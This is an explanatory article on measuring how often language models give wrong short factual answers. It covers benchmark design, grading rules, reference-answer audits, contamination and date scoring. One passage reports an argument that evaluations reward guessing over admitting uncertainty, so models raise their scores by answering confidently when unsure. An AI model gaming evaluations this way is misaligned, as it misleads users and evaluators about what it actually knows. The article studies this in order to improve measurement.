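# Hallucination rate on date, number, name and location answers: how to measure it response by response

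## What a response-level hallucination rate is

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently even when what they write is false. Researchers commonly call a false statement by such a model a hallucination, and a hallucination rate measures how often this happens. Published rates differ a good deal in what they count. A response-level hallucination rate is the share of a model's responses that state a wrong fact, with each response counted once, however long it is. It is simplest to measure on questions whose answer is a single date, number, name or location.

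### One question and three grades

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI. One example asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. Each question is stored with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as true. For this question, it is Wout Weghorst. A grader (a program, another language model or a person) compares each response with the reference answer and gives one of three grades.

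| Response | Grade | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst" | correct | contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | incorrect | contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge |
| "I don't know the answer to that question" | not attempted | does not give the full reference answer and does not contradict it |

A response that gives no answer, like the one in the last row, is an abstention.

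The basic formula comes from a different benchmark. Rahman, Usman and colleagues (2024), in *DefAn*, proposed what they call the FCH rate, for fact-contradicting hallucination:

FCH rate = (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / n

Here n is the number of responses, and Cᵢ is 1 if response i is incorrect and 0 otherwise. The three football responses have the values 0, 1 and 0, so the rate is 1/3, or 33%.

In a larger example, Rahman and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro for Kobe University's place in the 2022 QS university rankings, using 15 different wordings. The correct rank was 386th. Twelve of the 15 responses did not give it, so the rate was 12/15, or 0.80. Of those twelve, four gave the rank as 334, two gave a range such as 801–1000, and three stated that the university was not in the rankings at all. The formula counts every wrong response equally, so 334 counts the same as 62. One of the three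 correct responses was a full sentence, although the prompt had asked for the number only. That counts as a format failure, which is tallied separately and does not affect the FCH rate.

Because Cᵢ has only two values, it cannot tell a correct response from an abstention: both score 0. This is why the three grades are worth keeping next to the rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives the SimpleQA results of two of the company's models:

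| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but its share of wrong answers is nearly three times as high. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists these shares, 0.75 and 0.26, under the heading "hallucination rate", and they are calculated in the same way as the FCH rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper that shares its title with the OpenAI post, explains why the gap matters. It argues that most evaluations penalise a model for admitting uncertainty, so guessing can raise its score, as it can for a student in a hard exam.

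The three-grade scheme is still in use, but graders draw the lines between grades slightly differently. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, an incomplete answer that doesn't contradict the reference answer is graded not attempted. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) keep the same three labels but count incomplete answers as incorrect, and reserve not attempted for refusals, admissions of ignorance and answers too vague to make a claim. Suppose the question asks for the day, month and year on which an album went gold, the reference answer is October 23, 2018, and the model answers "2018". Wei and colleagues' rule excludes that response from the hallucination count, while a grader following the *Cortex* instructions could well include it. If five responses in a hundred are like this, the choice of rule can change the rate by up to five percentage points for the same set of responses.

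### Where the metric comes from

Before DefAn, few hallucination benchmarks simply reported the share of responses that were wrong. Rahman and colleagues include a table comparing DefAn with earlier benchmarks by the unit each one labels and the score it reports. DefAn's entries are "Response" and "Hallucination Rate". Three of the earlier benchmarks also label whole responses, but their scores are accuracy, F1 (a standard measure of how well a classifier detects its target) or structural similarity. The table lists two of the three, FELM and HaluEval-Wild, as benchmarks for detecting hallucinations, whereas DefAn is meant to measure how often a model produces them.

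A count of responses means little unless each response makes a single claim that can be right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues therefore write their prompts so that the response becomes "the sole claim". The Kobe prompts, for instance, end with an instruction to give only the exact numeric rank. The journal version, *DefAn* (2025), keeps both the formula and this design.

### Dates, numbers, names and locations

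DefAn's questions have four answer types, an answer type being the kind of fact that the question asks for.

| Answer type | A sample question from DefAn |
|---|---|
| Date | "What is Mary Pickford's birth date (mm/dd/yyyy)?" |
| Number | "What was the population of Australia in 2001?" |
| Name | "Which stadium hosted the 1994 FIFA World Cup final?" |
| Location | "What city was the 1962 FIFA World Cup final held in?" |

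Names are mostly names of people, but they also include stadium names and film titles. Locations are cities and countries. Numbers include ranks and answers to mathematics problems.

SimpleQA has no such restriction, but about 82% of its reference answers are dates, people, numbers or places. Wei and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers, and 32.8% were dates, 24.1% people, 15.3% numbers and 9.9% places. This is probably because the question writers needed questions with a single, indisputable answer, and these kinds of facts most readily provide one.

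They also suit automatic scoring. The answer is only a few characters or words long, so a program can look for it in the response and compare it with the benchmark's stored answer. *DefAn* (2025) compares this approach with the alternatives. With multiple-choice questions, a model can guess or favour the first option, and picking an option is different from producing an answer. Free-form answers need a judge. Another language model brings its own biases, and a person is too slow for a large dataset. *DefAn* compromises by asking for short answers in a prescribed form and checking them with regular expressions (text patterns that a program can search for), though it grants that none of these methods is perfectly accurate. Testing only short answers also limits coverage, and Wei and colleagues call it an open question whether a model that gets short answers right also gets its facts right in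 long ones.

### Counting responses and counting claims

Most requests to chatbots call for an answer longer than a date. A short biography may contain thirty separate facts, so a rate that counts biographies can differ greatly from one that counts facts. A claim-level rate is the share of separate factual statements that are wrong, counted across all responses.

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) checks responses claim by claim. Its benchmark has 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, including writing code, summarising articles and finding scientific references. Software breaks each response into "atomic units" and checks every unit against a source suited to the task. If a model writes a program, for example, the units are the packages the program imports, and the software checks whether each one exists in the public index of Python packages.

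The two ways of counting can give very different figures for the same text. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with k claims then has no errors with probability 0.98ᵏ, and at least one error with probability 1 − 0.98ᵏ.

| Claims per response | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 18% |
| 30 | 2% | 45% |
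| 100 | 2% | 87% |

So a model that is right 98% of the time, claim by claim, puts an error into nearly half of its thirty-claim answers.

Independence is a strong assumption, and real errors probably cluster. For example, a model that has mixed up two people with the same name will get most of the biography wrong. Clustering lowers the response-level rate. If answers contain thirty claims each and 2% of all claims are wrong, the response-level rate is 2% when every error falls in an answer that is entirely wrong, and 60% (30 × 2%) when no answer has more than one error. It can also be anything in between, so neither rate can be calculated from the other without knowing how the errors are distributed across answers.

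Claim-level error rates can be averaged in more than one way. HALoGEN (Ravichander et al.) calculates the share of claims that are wrong in each response, then averages those shares over the responses in which the model did not abstain. Suppose one response has two claims, another has eight, and each contains one error. Pooling the claims gives 2 out of 10, or 20%. The HALoGEN method averages 50% and 12.5%, which gives about 31%. The response-level rate is 100%, because both responses contain an error.

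OpenAI has published claim-level and response-level error figures for the same models. The GPT-5 card reports that, on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, gpt-5-main had a 26% smaller share of factual claims with an error than the older GPT-4o, and a 44% smaller share of responses with at least one major error. For gpt-5-thinking against the older o3, the reductions were 65% and 78%. The two measures differ partly because the claim figures include minor errors and the response figures do not. They also count different units, so the 44% reduction is not directly comparable with another company's claim-level result.

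When every response makes exactly one claim, the response-level and claim-level rates are equal. DefAn is designed this way, and this is the main advantage of single-answer questions. The rates can still differ if models abstain or volunteer details. An abstention makes no claim, so it counts in n at response level but not at claim level. As an example of volunteered detail, one response that Wei and colleagues list as correct adds the minutes in which Weghorst scored, which are not in the reference answer. In *HalluScore*, a benchmark of 827 questions in Arabic, Alansari and Luqman (2026) record invented extras of this kind separately, as partial hallucinations, when the main answer is right. They found few of them. Among the more accurate models, partial hallucinations were more common where answers were longer (Claude Opus averaged about 25 words per answer and GPT-5 about 8).

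OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses "response-level hallucination rate" for whether a model makes any error in its response, measured on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes. That matches the definition used here, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they are prone to error, and the responses can contain more than one claim. The resulting rate should not be compared with one from DefAn or SimpleQA.

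### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers agree more on how to calculate a hallucination rate than on what counts as a hallucination. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term's history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. Researchers first used it in machine translation, for output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As people started asking models questions without providing a source document, the term came to cover false statements in general. All of these uses continue, and three recent benchmarks each define hallucination differently.

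DefAn uses the term most broadly of the three. Its journal version describes a hallucination as a response not supported by the prompt or by verifiable facts, and every incorrect response adds to the FCH rate, including a wrong product in a multiplication problem. The argument for this is that false information damages a reader's trust whatever produced it, and that a program can easily apply the test to tens of thousands of responses. Some definitions are even broader. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable answers, which taken literally would include "I don't know" unless someone had put it in the set. It also counts answers that are true by luck, which no one could measure from the answers alone.

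Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, distinguish hallucination from factuality. They say a model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training data or its input. Factuality is correctness about the world, and judging it requires an outside authority, which can be hard to agree on and goes out of date. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2023 and a user asks in 2025 for the latest Summer Olympics. The answer "Tokyo" is false but matches what the model learned, so by this definition it is a factual error but not a hallucination. They make this distinction because the two problems have different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when unsure reduces hallucination without adding any knowledge, while giving it documents to consult improves factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction.

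Ravichander and colleagues traced some models' errors back to the training text and found that invented software packages often already appeared there. HALoGEN counts those as hallucinations, but Bang and colleagues' definition would seem to exclude many of them. That definition is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data. To get around this, Bang and colleagues draw their short-answer questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have seen. They too then compare each response with a reference answer, so in practice their definition affects the choice of questions more than the grading.

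Alansari and Luqman count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact. If the model expresses doubt, they count the answer as an error, because the model has not put the information forward as true. Under their written rules for human annotators, a cautious answer or "I don't know" is not a hallucination, but an answer with a phrase such as "many people believe" is. Liu and colleagues give this distinction some support by insisting that "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. SimpleQA does not exempt hedged wrong answers. Wei and colleagues list "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" as an incorrect response. If hedged answers are exempt, a model could lower its rate by hedging everything, and the grader has to judge tone as well as fact.

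The effect of choosing one definition over another depends on the model. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in a test, 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. Of the 40 wrong answers, ten express doubt and five repeat a mistake from the training data. The hallucination rate is 40% by DefAn's definition, 35% by HalluLens's and 30% by HalluScore's.

Liu and colleagues offer a definition that can be used to compare these positions. They count a response as containing a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to a reference that the evaluator must specify. The reference might be the world, a document or a database, and the simplest case is a fixed answer stored with the question.

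From here on, "hallucination" means that simplest case, a response that the grader marks incorrect against the reference answer, whether or not the model sounded sure and whatever its training data contained. An abstention is not a hallucination. This combines DefAn's usage with SimpleQA's third grade, for abstentions. The definition is preferable here because anyone with the questions, the reference answers and access to the model can check the result, whereas HalluLens's sense depends on training data that few people can see and HalluScore's depends on a reading of tone. The drawback is that the rate counts an invented birth date and a faithfully repeated misprint in the same way.

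## Writing questions and reference answers

A grader compares each response only with the reference answer, so any fault in the question or reference answer distorts the hallucination rate. For example, the grader may count a true answer to a badly worded question as a hallucination.

### What a usable question needs

Wei and colleagues gave SimpleQA's question writers a list of requirements. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, used a similar list for FACTS Parametric, Google's set of 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. Together, the two lists can be summarized as five checks.

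1. **One answer.** The question asks for a single fact, and nobody could reasonably defend a second answer.
2. **A stated scope.** "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with Chicago or with the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the writer has to ask "which city" or "which company". For the same reason, "when" becomes "what year" or "what date".
3. **An answer that does not change.** A character in a running television series may have a new partner next year. Asking about her partner in Season 13 fixes the answer. Wei and colleagues did not let writers simply add "as of 2023", which they thought contrived.
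4. **A source.** The writer saves a link to a page that supports the answer. Cheng and colleagues accept only facts that a Wikipedia article confirms, because most models have probably trained on Wikipedia.
5. **A requested format.** The question names the unit, the number of decimal places or the parts of the date. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a 6,000-question benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, do this throughout. Their question about the heating value of coal coke asks for million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

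Cheng and colleagues also exclude yes/no questions, since a model can get half of those right by guessing.

Question writers can easily miss a second answer. One of the sample questions in *DefAn* is "What film won the Oscar for best picture in 2015?" The Academy Awards take place early in the year and honour films from the year before. *Birdman* won at the ceremony in February 2015, while *Spotlight*, a 2015 film, won in February 2016. Another sample question dates Gary Oldman's Oscar to 2017, although he received it in March 2018 for a 2017 film. *DefAn* therefore seems to use the year of the film, and its reference answer would probably make *Birdman* wrong. A repaired version could read, "Which film won Best Picture at the Academy Awards ceremony held in February 2015? Give the title only." That has one answer, and a writer who wants *Spotlight* can change the year to 2016.

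Jackson and colleagues give a similar example from law. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many answers, so they added the court (the Privy Council) and the year of the decision (2020). They deleted questions they could not fix, including one about the output of a copper mine at a given copper price and one about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The documentation question has a definite answer, but it tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python.

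### DefAn: templates filled from tables

Rahman and colleagues needed tens of thousands of prompts, far too many to write comfortably by hand. They scraped data from official websites into spreadsheets, and experts wrote a sample question for each kind of fact. Python scripts then combined the questions with the spreadsheet rows. Outside the Math domain, every question appears in 15 wordings, which ChatGPT drafted and people checked. The journal version of *DefAn* gives the number of unique questions behind the prompts.

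| Domain | What the questions ask for | Unique questions, public | Unique questions, hidden | Public prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | World Cup finals: winner, stadium, attendance | 87 | 67 | 1,305 |
| Census Australia | population by region, year and age group | 527 | 67 | 7,905 |
| Nobel Prize | winners | 653 | 67 | 9,795 |
| Entertainment | Oscar winners, their films and birth dates | 581 | 67 | 8,715 |
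| World Organizations | when countries joined two international bodies | 183 | 67 | 2,745 |
| QS Ranking | university ranks, 2022 to 2024 | 1,433 | 67 | 21,495 |
| Conference Venue | host cities of research conferences | 61 | 30 | 915 |
| Math | arithmetic, algebra and word problems | 15,218 | 1,005 | 15,218 |
| Total | | 18,743 | 1,437 | 68,093 |

The hidden set has 7,485 prompts. Many prompts end with a format instruction, such as "first name + last name only" for a person or "mm/dd/yyyy" for a date.

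The Sports domain shows how the templates work. It seems to cover seven facts about the final of each of the 22 men's World Cups from 1930 to 2022: the date, winner, runner-up, stadium, city, host country and attendance. That makes 154 questions, which matches the total of 87 public and 67 hidden ones.

Templates take little work, and they copy the reference answer directly from an official table, which leaves little room for typing mistakes. But a template can produce a faulty question when a row doesn't fit it. The 1950 World Cup, for instance, ended with a group of four teams and had no official final, so a question about "the final" has a false premise for that year.

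Shared prizes are a bigger problem. Another of DefAn's sample questions asks who won the 2001 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Eric Cornell, Wolfgang Ketterle and Carl Wieman shared. Some of the Nobel prompts include an instruction to give one name if there are several, but this doesn't determine which name counts as correct. If the reference answer held only one winner, and a model that could name all three picked one at random, the grader would mark it wrong two times in three. The benchmark builder can avoid this by accepting any of the winners as correct, or by leaving out shared prizes.

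Math questions such as "5555 × 9999 = ?" have a single answer (55,544,445), but a model that gets one wrong has miscalculated rather than misremembered. DefAn's broad definition counts both kinds of error as hallucinations. That is defensible, but Math errors can dominate the result. Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of the recall prompts and 90% of the Math prompts. Math makes up 22% of the public prompts, so the overall rate is 36%. But Math also makes up 81% of the unique questions, so the rate would be 77% if each question counted once, however many wordings it has. A measure of how well a model recalls facts should leave Math out and report it separately.

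All nine models in the journal version have an FCH rate of 1.00 in the Census domain, on both the public and hidden sets. Few people would expect a model to remember how many children under five lived in New South Wales in 2001. Questions like this raise every model's rate by the same amount, so they don't help identify which model knows more.

### SimpleQA: two people for every question

OpenAI paid people, whom it calls AI trainers, to write the questions for SimpleQA. According to Wei and colleagues, a trainer wrote a question and an answer and supplied a link. ChatGPT then checked the question against a set of rules, and any question that broke one, for example by omitting a unit or having an answer likely to change, went back to its writer. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer, and also judged whether it had a single, lasting answer. The question stayed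 only if the two answers matched and the second trainer had no objection. The trainers' links also had to come from at least two different websites.

Questions also had to be difficult. While writing a question, the trainer saw answers to it from four OpenAI models and could continue only if at least one was wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) states this rule more loosely, as a requirement for most questions.

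The writers could choose their own subjects, which probably helps explain why about a third of the answers are dates and only a tenth are places. This freedom also led them to rely heavily on Wikipedia, which is among the links for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. Two people who read the same Wikipedia article will usually agree, even where the article is wrong. The two-website rule helps, but many sites copy from Wikipedia.

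### Auditing the reference answers

Wei and colleagues then had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen finished questions. ChatGPT marked 56 of the new answers as not matching the reference answers, and the researchers reviewed all 56 by hand.

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT rejected an answer that did match | 15 |
| The third trainer gave an incomplete answer | 7 |
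| The third trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or reference answer had a real fault | 28 |

In the sample, 2.8% of questions were faulty, which the researchers round to about 3%. At that rate, about 120 questions in the whole benchmark would be faulty. The researchers found three common causes. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable sources disagreed. History.com and Wikipedia, for example, give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Other questions had two right answers, such as one that asked what year a Vancouver fair exhibited John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, which was there in both 2014 and 2015.

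The 3% is best read as a minimum, because the audit could find a fault only if the third trainer disagreed with the first two, and all three would agree if they trusted the same wrong page. The mix of faults also depends on the material. In a benchmark of database questions, where the reference answers are code, *SALUS* (2026) attributes 134 of 166 errors to the code and 14 to ambiguous questions.

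### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

A year later, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reviewed SimpleQA again. In *SimpleQA Verified*, they cut it to 1,000 questions and reported how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored after each step. The score is F1, which here combines the share of all questions the model answers correctly with the share of attempted questions it answers correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts nearly every question, so its F1 is close to its percentage of correct answers.

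| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Drop near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Drop questions whose source sites restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Drop questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numeric answers an accepted range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
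| Drop questions that all leading models solve | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the questions were cut for reasons other than wrong answers. The original benchmark had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, apparently because a writer had found an easy pattern to repeat. These made up 2.7% of the benchmark, so a model could lose that many percentage points just by not knowing Colombian local history. Smaller clusters covered vehicle registration codes in India and episodes of *South Park*. Balancing the answer types lowered dates to 22% of the questions and raised places to 15%, according to *SimpleQA Verified*, a page where the research group Epoch AI reports its own runs of the benchmark.

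Conflicting sources accounted for 145 of the deletions, or 12% of the 1,218 questions that remained at that stage. Haas and colleagues corrected reference answers instead of deleting questions where they could. They also fixed dates with the wrong precision. If a question asks for a month and year but the reference answer includes a day, a strict grader may mark a complete answer as incomplete. If the question asks for the full date but the reference answer has only the year, a grader can't use it to check the day and month.

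Errors can remain even after this much cleaning. Haas and colleagues print a sample question about the latitude of Lilongwe in decimal format. The reference answer is 33.7738, with an accepted range from 33.7586 to 33.8022. But Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, lies at about 13.99° south and 33.77° east, so the reference answer is the city's longitude. A grader following it would mark −13.99 incorrect and accept the longitude from a model that had confused the two coordinates. The researchers had compared numeric answers with their sources, allowing a difference of 5%, which should have caught the mistake, but a later step gave the wrong number an accepted range.

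One published example in FACTS Parametric has the question "cristian mijares record" and the reference answer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. A boxer's record can change with every fight, but the question gives no date. The benchmark also lists the answer type as "Person", although the answer is three numbers. A mislabelled type doesn't change the overall hallucination rate, but it puts the response in the wrong row in a breakdown by type.

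Because of cases like these, *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) recommends that benchmark papers state whether their labels measure agreement with a reference or factual correctness. For the Lilongwe question, the two criteria give opposite labels.

Some ways of looking for such errors take less work than having a person answer every question again. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes one for multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. It flags a question when at least half of the models choose the same answer and that answer differs from the reference. A model with web search then checks the flagged questions against trusted sources. Of 998 flagged questions, 238 (24%) had a wrong reference answer, while in 653 the reference was right and the models had given the same wrong answer. The same method could work for short answers, and it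 would probably flag Lilongwe if most models get the latitude right. But it cannot replace a person or a source, because among the flagged questions the models' shared answer was wrong far more often than the reference.

Flagging questions this way also doesn't show how many errors a benchmark has. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper says that this leaves the overall error rate unmeasured, and that only a random audit would establish it. A benchmark builder with limited time can use flagging to find errors to fix, then have someone check a few hundred random questions to estimate how many are left.

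### Choosing questions that models fail

By design, all of these benchmarks except DefAn favour questions that models get wrong, because a test on which every model scores 98% cannot distinguish between them. The resulting hallucination rate therefore does not estimate how often a model is wrong in everyday use.

For example, suppose a model always answers 800 of 1,000 ordinary questions correctly and has an even chance of being wrong on each of the other 200. Its hallucination rate on the full set is 10%. SimpleQA's rule, with this model supplying all four answers, keeps a question only if at least one answer is wrong. This removes all 800 easy questions. Each hard question stays with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, so about 188 remain. When the model answers those again, it is wrong half the time, so its measured rate rises from 10% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed.

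Wei and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, but they had picked the questions using GPT-4 models, which may have affected that rate. Question selection also changed scores in the last step of SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues dropped 73 questions that the leading models all solved, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. Earlier cleaning had made the benchmark easier, and they made it harder again to leave room for future models to improve.

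It is less clear whether selection also distorts the ranking of models. Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check for this, and found that questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models were also hard for Claude. That is somewhat reassuring, but results on SimpleQA Verified suggest that selection can affect the ranking. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose its hardest questions. GPT-4o and two Claude models from the generation after 3.7 Sonnet then scored significantly lower on it than on the original SimpleQA, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored significantly higher. The newer Gemini models' scores barely changed, so the pattern is not consistent, but a model that helped to choose the questions should probably not be compared with one that didn't.

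Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by filtering questions with five open-weight models (models that anyone can download), none of which appears in their main comparison. They kept only the questions that all five failed, but a model "failed" at that stage if it disagreed with a provisional answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had web search. This may slightly favour Gemini models, since a Gemini model had already found a Wikipedia-supported answer to each question. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 wrote and revised the questions, and their wording may suit models of the same family.

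Selecting hard questions also raises the share with wrong reference answers, because a correct response to such a question is marked wrong and the question looks hard. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and all the filtering models fail the same 30% of the other 970. The filter keeps 291 sound questions and all 30 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 3% to about 9%. This may partly explain why Haas and colleagues had to delete 12% of their questions over conflicting sources when the original audit had found only 3% to be faulty. It is also a reason to check reference answers after filtering and not only before. Cheng and colleagues have three people verify every question that passes the filter.

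### Leaked questions and hidden sets

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. This contamination lowers the measured hallucination rate without making the model more reliable. If a model would otherwise get 40% of the questions wrong but has memorised the answers to 30% of all the questions, its measured rate falls to 28%, provided the memorised questions are no easier or harder than the rest. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified.

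A model with web search can find the answers online even if it never trained on them. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such models come across benchmark material while searching. Older question sets are the worst affected because many websites have copied them, but recent ones leak too. Switching search off solves this for a test of memory. Haas and colleagues do this, and note that models with tools switched on get nearly every question in SimpleQA Verified right.

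The usual defence against contamination through training is to keep some questions secret. Jackson and colleagues publish only 10% of AA-Omniscience. FACTS Parametric has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions, and the data science platform Kaggle runs all the evaluations. A model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably seen the public questions. This comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, and DefAn's are not. GPT-4o's FCH rate on university rankings is 0.55 on the public set and 0.29 on the hidden one, while on Oscar questions it is 0.03 and 0.24. Differences this large, in both directions, are better evidence of how the questions were divided than of contamination.

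Some of DefAn's hidden questions may also be predictable from the public ones. If the Sports domain consists of seven facts about each of 22 tournaments, anyone with the 87 public questions can work out the other 67. A benchmark built from templates and public tables needs to hold back whole tables or whole kinds of question, because holding back individual rows protects very little.

Keeping reference answers secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Anyone with an atlas can find the Lilongwe mistake, but only because Haas and colleagues published the question. In a fully hidden set, the same mistake could remain for years. An even split between public and private questions, as in FACTS Parametric, is a reasonable compromise because outsiders can audit the public half and estimate roughly how many errors to expect in the private half.

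## Scoring dates and numbers

The hallucination rate depends on which responses the grader accepts as a match, even when the question is sound and its reference answer is true. Dates and numbers need careful rules because people write them in many ways and a response can be close to the reference answer without equalling it.

### Putting dates into one form

Under the strictest rule, exact match, a response is correct only if it equals the reference answer. On raw text, this would reject "Jan 15, 2024" when the reference answer is "2024-01-15". Graders therefore normalise dates first, converting them all to one form. *DefAn* uses regular expressions for this. *MemPilot* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, uses a language model as the grader and instructs it to accept any unambiguous format, such as "15/01/2024".

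That date is unambiguous only because 15 cannot be a month. "03/04/1950" means 4 March to most American readers and 3 April to most British ones, and no conversion can resolve the ambiguity. The same is true of every date with a day from 1 to 12, unless the day and the month are the same number. These dates make up 132 days of a 365-day year, or 36%.

*DefAn* specifies the date format in the prompt, for example by asking for Mary Pickford's birth date as mm/dd/yyyy. She was born on April 8, 1892, so the expected answer is 04/08/1892. If a model gives the right date but writes the day first, a program will read its answer, 08/04/1892, as August 4, and the response counts as a hallucination even though only the format is wrong. Asking for the month as a word ("8 April 1892") avoids this.

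Some historical dates have two correct forms because countries changed from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar at different times, Britain in 1752 and Russia in 1918. Isaac Newton was born on 25 December 1642 by the calendar then used in England and on 4 January 1643 by the Gregorian calendar, so neither answer is a hallucination. The question can name the calendar, or the benchmark can store both dates. *Blind Men and the Elephant*, a benchmark of facts on which sources disagree, lists both 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's birth because some sources give the date of her baptism. Listing two dates is better than accepting every date between them as well, which in Newton's case would add nine wrong dates.

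### Answers less or more precise than the question

SimpleQA asks on what day, month and year the Colombian municipality of Tipacoque was created. The reference answer is November 28, 1968. Here is how three responses fare once the grader has normalised the dates:

| Response | Exact match | SimpleQA's three grades, as defined |
|---|---|---|
| "1968" | incorrect | not attempted |
| "November 1968" | incorrect | not attempted |
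| "28 November 1969" | incorrect | incorrect |

The hallucination rate for these responses is 100% under exact match and 33% under the three-grade scheme. Exact match scores a true but incomplete date the same as a false one.

In practice, the three-grade scheme treats incomplete answers less clearly than its definitions suggest. Wei and colleagues' grading prompt includes a question about the names of Barack Obama's children and lists "Malia." as an incorrect answer, although it is only incomplete. A language model that follows this example could well mark "1968" incorrect too. In their audit, Wei and colleagues also call answers "actually incorrect" if they gave only the year when the question asked for month and year.

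Other graders also use different rules. *Judging the Judges* (2024), a study of language models as graders, counts "December" as incorrect when the reference answer is "December 20". Jackson and colleagues add a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail, and they don't count these as hallucinations. *MMhops-R1* (2025), a benchmark of multi-step questions about images and text, has the most lenient rule. It accepts a year that is off by one, so it would count both "1968" and "28 November 1969" as correct. That may be reasonable for testing reasoning, but a hallucination rate should count a wrong year as wrong.

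A workable rule is to compare the response with the reference answer part by part:

- If the response gives every part the question asks for, and all of them match, it is correct.
- If any part contradicts the reference answer, it is incorrect. "May 1968" and "1969" both fail on this ground.
- If the parts given are right but something is missing, it is not attempted.

Under the last of these, a model could answer every date question with "the twentieth century" and rarely be wrong. This would show up in the share of responses graded not attempted.

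If a question asks only for the year of an event that happened on 28 November 1968, a response giving that full date is correct. "3 May 1968" is also graded correct if the reference answer is just "1968", because the grader has nothing to check the day and month against. If the reference answer contains the full date, "3 May 1968" contradicts it and is graded incorrect. Storing each reference answer at the precision the question asks for keeps grading consistent, and an evaluator who cares about invented extra details can count them separately.

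The hallucination rate also depends on how precise an answer the question asks for. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when a man named Mark Bils was born. The answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The year was right, so the model had probably learned the year but not the day or month. Suppose a model always answers, and gives the correct birth year for 80 people out of 100 but the correct full birth date for only 50. Its hallucination rate is 20% if the questions ask for the year and 50% if they ask for the full date.

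To separate truth from detail, Yona and colleagues store several reference answers for each question, ordered from most to least precise. A response is accurate if it matches any of them. It also gets an informativeness score of

e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the position of the most precise reference answer that it matches, and λ sets how quickly the score falls. With λ = 0.5, a full date scores 1, a month and year 0.61 and a year alone 0.37. The researchers also tried sampling several responses and having a model state only what they had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". Accuracy by this measure then rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average. So some of the errors on date questions come from a model giving more detail than it knows, and a rate from full-date questions isn't comparable with one from year questions.

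### Counting days

Durations are also hard to score because people count them differently. One SimpleQA question asks how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India, in years and days. His term ran from July 12, 1985 to December 20, 1986. Subtracting the dates gives 1 year and 161 days, but that leaves out one of the end days. Counting every day he held office gives 1 year and 162 days.

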